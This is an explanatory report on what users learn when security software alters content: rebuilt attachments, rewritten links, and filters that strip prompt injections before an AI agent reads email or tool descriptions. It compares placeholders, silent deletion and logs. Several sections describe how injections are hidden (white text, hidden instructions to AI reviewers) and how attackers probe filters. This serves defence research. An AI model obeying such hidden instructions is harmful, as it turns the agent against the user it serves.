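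Lowering the scores of untrusted memories by a large enough penalty worked well when the agent could find its answers in trusted memories. Accuracy under an attack that planted false memories rose from 32% to 70%. But when the true answers came from untrusted sources, the system did not retrieve the evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. The penalty was more than half the maximum a memory could score for relevance, so relevant untrusted memories ranked below less relevant trusted ones. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted memories in the results instead of lowering their scores, but has not yet built such a system.

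## Can people trust content that has been altered?

A missing macro or footnote does less harm if the reader knows that it is missing. If software rebuilds a buyer's order form and leaves out the total, she can ring the supplier for it or ask her IT department for the original form, but only if she knows about the change. How far she can rely on the rebuilt form depends on whether she knows it was changed, whether she can recover the original, and whether the change makes her trust the remaining content too much or too little.

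### Notices on rebuilt files

One widely sold email gateway lets administrators choose whether to tell recipients that an attachment has been altered. Fortinet's *file content-disarm-reconstruct*, part of a manual for administrators, describes a setting that adds the notice "Attachment has been reconstructed" for cleaned attachments, but the setting is off by default. The default list of things to remove from Office files includes comments, tracked changes, footnotes, endnotes and authors' names. An administrator who turns on content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) and changes nothing else will therefore deliver documents without their footnotes and without a notice. If a footnote says that the oak price excludes delivery, Marta will take the price as final.

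Turning the notice on helps only a little, because its wording is the same whatever the gateway removed. If removing an author's name counts as cleaning, most Office attachments will carry the notice, and Marta will learn almost nothing from it about any one of them. A better notice would leave out routine metadata and list the removed items that affect her, such as a macro or a footnote.

Marta also needs a way to get the original. An organisation that keeps originals in quarantine has to decide who can release them. If Marta can do it with one click, she will probably do so whenever a form doesn't work, and the macro will reach her anyway. If only the IT department can, she may wait a day for a harmless price list. New Zealand's rule for suspicious files, which requires approval from a trusted party other than the sender, would also work here, though with the same delay.

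CDR breaks the digital signature on a file. Emails have a similar signature, called DKIM, which the sender's mail system adds. Abnormal AI, an email security company, warns that changing a message's body can invalidate this signature unless the gateway signs the message again or checks the signature first. Otherwise a broken signature is no longer a useful sign of tampering, because the recipient's own gateway could have broken it. If the gateway checks the signature first and reports the result, that information is preserved, but Marta has to rely on the gateway because she can no longer check the signature herself.

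### What studies of email warnings measured

The closest evidence on notices comes from studies of phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or running malicious software. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, sent a fake canteen voucher to 7,044 accounts at a German university hospital, divided into 12 groups of 587. One group received the plain email, and each of the others received a version with one protective measure. The researchers counted how many people used the login form on the fake website. The last column below converts their percentages into approximate numbers of people.

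| Change to the email | Reduction in logins | Logins per 587 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 97 |
| "External" tag in the subject line | 17% (not significant) | 80 |
| Sender's display name removed | 18% (not significant) | 79 |
| Banner saying the email is external | 53% | 46 |
| Links disabled | 61% | 38 |
| Phishing warning in plain text | 80% | 19 |
| Phishing warning in colour | 83% | 16 |
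| Warning in colour, sender's name replaced | 94% | 6 |

Warnings that an email was dangerous worked much better than labels that only gave its origin. The notice "Attachment has been reconstructed" is closer to a label, because it describes what the software did without telling the reader what to do. It is therefore unlikely to change behaviour by anywhere near 80%.

The last row is the most relevant to rewriting. In that version, the email system replaced the sender's name with a statement that the address was untrustworthy, moved the real address into the banner, and explained why. It altered the message openly and let readers still find the original information. This version had the best result, but it beat the ordinary coloured warning by only about ten people, which may be partly due to chance.

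Disabling links also alters the message, but people could still paste the address into a browser. Among administrative and IT staff, logins fell only from about 12 to 11 per 100 accounts.

All these warnings appeared on phishing emails, so the study can't show how often staff would distrust an honest email with the same banner. Tolsdorf and colleagues consider their results an upper limit, because false alarms in daily use would make people pay less attention to the warnings.

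More detail does not seem to make a warning more effective. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros. Those who saw a short warning took 998, and those who saw one listing the reasons for suspicion took 893. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant. But even if detail in a modification notice does not improve security, a reader who wants a missing part back needs to know which part is missing.

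Reassurance may also make people too trusting. In the same study, half the employees were shown a training page if they fell for a test email, and this group went on to fall for more of them than the other half did. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Lain and colleagues suggest this false sense of security as one possible explanation. A notice that a file is clean might have a similar effect, though none of these studies tested one. Such a file could still be harmful, since CDR can remove every macro from a fraudulent invoice and leave the criminal's bank details in place.

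In *Assessing Suspicious Emails with Banner Warnings Among Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sharevski and Zeidieh (2024) studied 21 people using email in realistic conditions and found that they tended to miss the warning banners or not use them.

### Rewritten links that look safe

Link rewriting, which sends each click through a security company's server, can change what people see before they click. According to CNSIT's *Avanan Email Security*, a guide for users of one such service, the change depends on the email program. Some users see a new address, some see the original destination when they point at the link, and others see no change.

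There seems to be no published study of how people judge rewritten links. In the closest study, *What is this URL's Destination?*, Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020) asked 1,929 people where various web addresses would lead. Most people looked for a familiar name and assumed it was the destination. On average, they answered 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly when the name was in the part of the address that determines the destination, but only 1.2 when it was in another part.

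One of the test addresses was built much like a rewritten link, with Facebook's name at the front and Twitter's at the end. In about 76% of answers, people correctly expected it to lead to Facebook, and in only 8% they expected it to redirect to another site. With a rewritten link, though, the same habit would lead people to pick the security company and miss the final destination. Albakry and colleagues also found that people felt safer about an address if they thought it led to the organisation it named, but were wary of shortened links. A rewritten link resembles both, so it could attract too much trust or too little.

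Attackers have used link-rewriting services to make phishing links look safe. Cloudflare's *Attackers abusing Proofpoint & Intermedia link wrapping to deliver phishing payloads* (2025) describes campaigns in June and July of that year that led to fake Microsoft login pages. The attackers had gained access to email accounts protected by link rewriting, so the security companies' systems put a trusted address in front of the malicious one.

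Cloudflare writes that victims are "much more likely to click" on such links, but gives no measurement, and it sells a competing product. The abuse itself is better supported. LevelBlue's *Weaponizing Safe Links* reports that attackers have also passed links through several companies' services in a row, which was rare in 2024 but spread during 2025. One link went through six layers of rewriting by four companies. In LevelBlue's sample of phishing emails, links with at least three layers first appeared in mid-2025 and peaked in January 2026. (LevelBlue sells email security too.)

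As Abnormal AI points out, a rewritten link guarantees only that a check will run, not that the destination is safe. Making people examine the real address before they visit it can help. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested this with 2,673 people, using small tasks based on clicking, highlighting or retyping. The tasks protected people against phishing better than ordinary email did. But they slowed people down by 7 to 10 seconds on average, were somewhat more annoying, and led people to mistake more legitimate links for phishing.

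### When the user and the agent read different versions

Everyone at Marta's workshop normally reads the same rebuilt file with CDR, but with an agent, Marta still has the original email in her inbox while her assistant reads a filtered copy. Suppose she asks what the supplier needs, and the filter has deleted the sentence about confirming quantities by Thursday. The assistant mentions the signed form but not the deadline, and nothing in its answer shows that anything is missing.

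She can find the deadline by opening the email, but she has no particular reason to. Even if she does, she can't tell whether the filter deleted the sentence or the model missed it. Asking again might fix a miss, but it would not bring back text that the filter deletes every time.

The filter can also remove text that Marta can't see in the original email. If it removes white text on a white background and the assistant reports an attack, she may open the email, see nothing wrong and conclude that the warning was a false alarm.

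No study seems to have measured how far people trust an agent that reads filtered content. The email studies can't fill this gap because their participants saw a warning next to the message it concerned, whereas an agent's user may see only the answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) is a little closer, as it reports how 192 people said they deal with false statements from language models. They often checked answers that mattered to them professionally or personally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. The study didn't cover filters, though, and omissions are probably harder to notice than false statements because they leave no odd sentence to make the reader suspicious.

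When someone asks Google's assistant, Gemini, to summarise several emails and one contains a malicious prompt, Gemini leaves out that email and displays "Some content was excluded for security reasons", according to Google's guide for administrators. The user then knows the summary is incomplete and can report a mistake. But the notice does not identify the excluded email, so someone who asked about 40 messages would have to work out which one is missing.

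### Silent deletion, placeholders and logs

Many filters don't show where they have deleted text. SONAR, which removes sentences that don't fit the user's request, puts nothing in their place. If it marks every sentence for removal, it keeps the least suspicious one so that the agent has something to read, but it doesn't indicate that the rest is gone. Datta and colleagues report that this happened in fewer than 6.2% of the prompts they tested.

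*VIGIL* (2026) describes a filter for the text that tells an agent what each tool does. The filter is instructed to delete anything doubtful and return only the cleaned text, so no record remains that anything was doubtful. The detector in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) always runs, but developers can turn off the deletion. They could then use the detector's results to warn the user and leave the text intact, although the agent would still read the attack.

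With a placeholder, the agent can at least see that something is missing. SPILLWAY uses one for some of the passages it removes, and keeps the removed text as evidence. Pydantic, which makes tools for building agents, offers a component that can replace a whole rejected tool output with a notice that the content was blocked. By default, the component only reports the risk and passes the output on.

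Leaving a placeholder where content was removed does not have to weaken security. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a system that replaces content with a notice when a cryptographic check cannot confirm its source. Across 37 models, attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time when the content stayed in place and 0.88% when the notice replaced it. The 41,455 responses came from only 44 distinct prompts, so the test covers less variety than its size suggests. It also did not compare the notice with silent deletion, so it does not show whether agents do anything useful with a placeholder, such as telling the user about it.

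A log of what was removed lets someone investigate later. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) proposes one for academic journals, because some manuscripts have contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Software would remove invisible text, metadata and macros before three language models and then three human reviewers read the paper. It would keep a log of what it removed and where, for use in audits, and never show it to the reviewers. If a PDF's hidden text layer did not match the visible page, the software would flag the file for a person to inspect, since the mismatch may be evidence of tampering.

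Hiding the log makes some sense, because a note about deleted text could prejudice a reviewer even if the software had made a mistake. Boos also hides the language models' scores so that they don't influence the reviewers. But without the log, a reviewer who finds a gap in the argument can't tell whether the author or the software caused it.

The system locks the original paper to keep its author anonymous, and the editor can open it only after accepting the paper. An editor who suspects that the software deleted something important from a weak paper would have to accept it before checking. The proposal has no pilot data, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

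| Method | What the agent can tell | What the user can tell | Checking the removal later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deletion | Nothing | Nothing, unless they compare the answer with the original | Possible only if the original survives |
| Placeholder | Something is missing | Something is missing, if the agent mentions it | Possible only if the original survives |
| Stored log | Nothing | Nothing, unless they have access | Possible for anyone with access |

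A system can combine these methods, as SPILLWAY does. When several agents pass work to one another, a log also has to track content as it moves between them. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a ledger that records each passage's trust score and its influence on later agents. An investigator could use the ledger to trace a strange answer to its source, though in the proposal it is mainly meant to show a model which passages to rely on less.

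### How much to disclose

The main argument for telling users that content has been altered is that they can correct mistakes. Marta knows that her supplier sets deadlines, but a filter may lack that information. There is also some evidence that people will keep reporting suspicious emails if reporting is easy. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for it and found no sign that they tired of using it over 15 months. Excluding test emails, staff reported 7,191 messages, and software handled all but 689, leaving the IT department about 1.5 a day. Nobody has shown that people would report missing sentences as reliably.

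Frequent notices may defeat this purpose. ISACA's *Being Warned* describes a meeting at an organisation where about 95% of emails carried a warning banner, and staff groaned at the mention of the banner. This is one anecdote, but a banner on nearly every email would do little to distinguish the risky ones. Hoxhunt, a company that sells security training, argues that people also come to place more trust in emails without a banner, which helps attackers who manage to hide it. Hoxhunt gives no measurement of this effect.

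Notices may also help attackers. The Hacker News (2025) reports a warning from Google that attackers increasingly adapt their methods to the defences they face. A notice that quoted the deleted words and named the rule responsible would make that easier, though it is unclear by how much. In the human test of CommandSans, attackers could see exactly which words the filter removed and rarely got past it, but the test had no comparison group of attackers who could not see the removed words.

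Hiding a removal from users offers limited protection, because an attacker who can use the same product can often tell from its answers whether an injection worked. The attacker would learn little more from a short notice that something is missing, but could learn a lot from the name of the rule that removed it. One compromise is to show users the short notice, with a link to the original where opening it is safe, and keep the rule and the deleted words in a log for administrators. The log also needs protection, since it will contain private messages that the filter removed by mistake as well as attacks.
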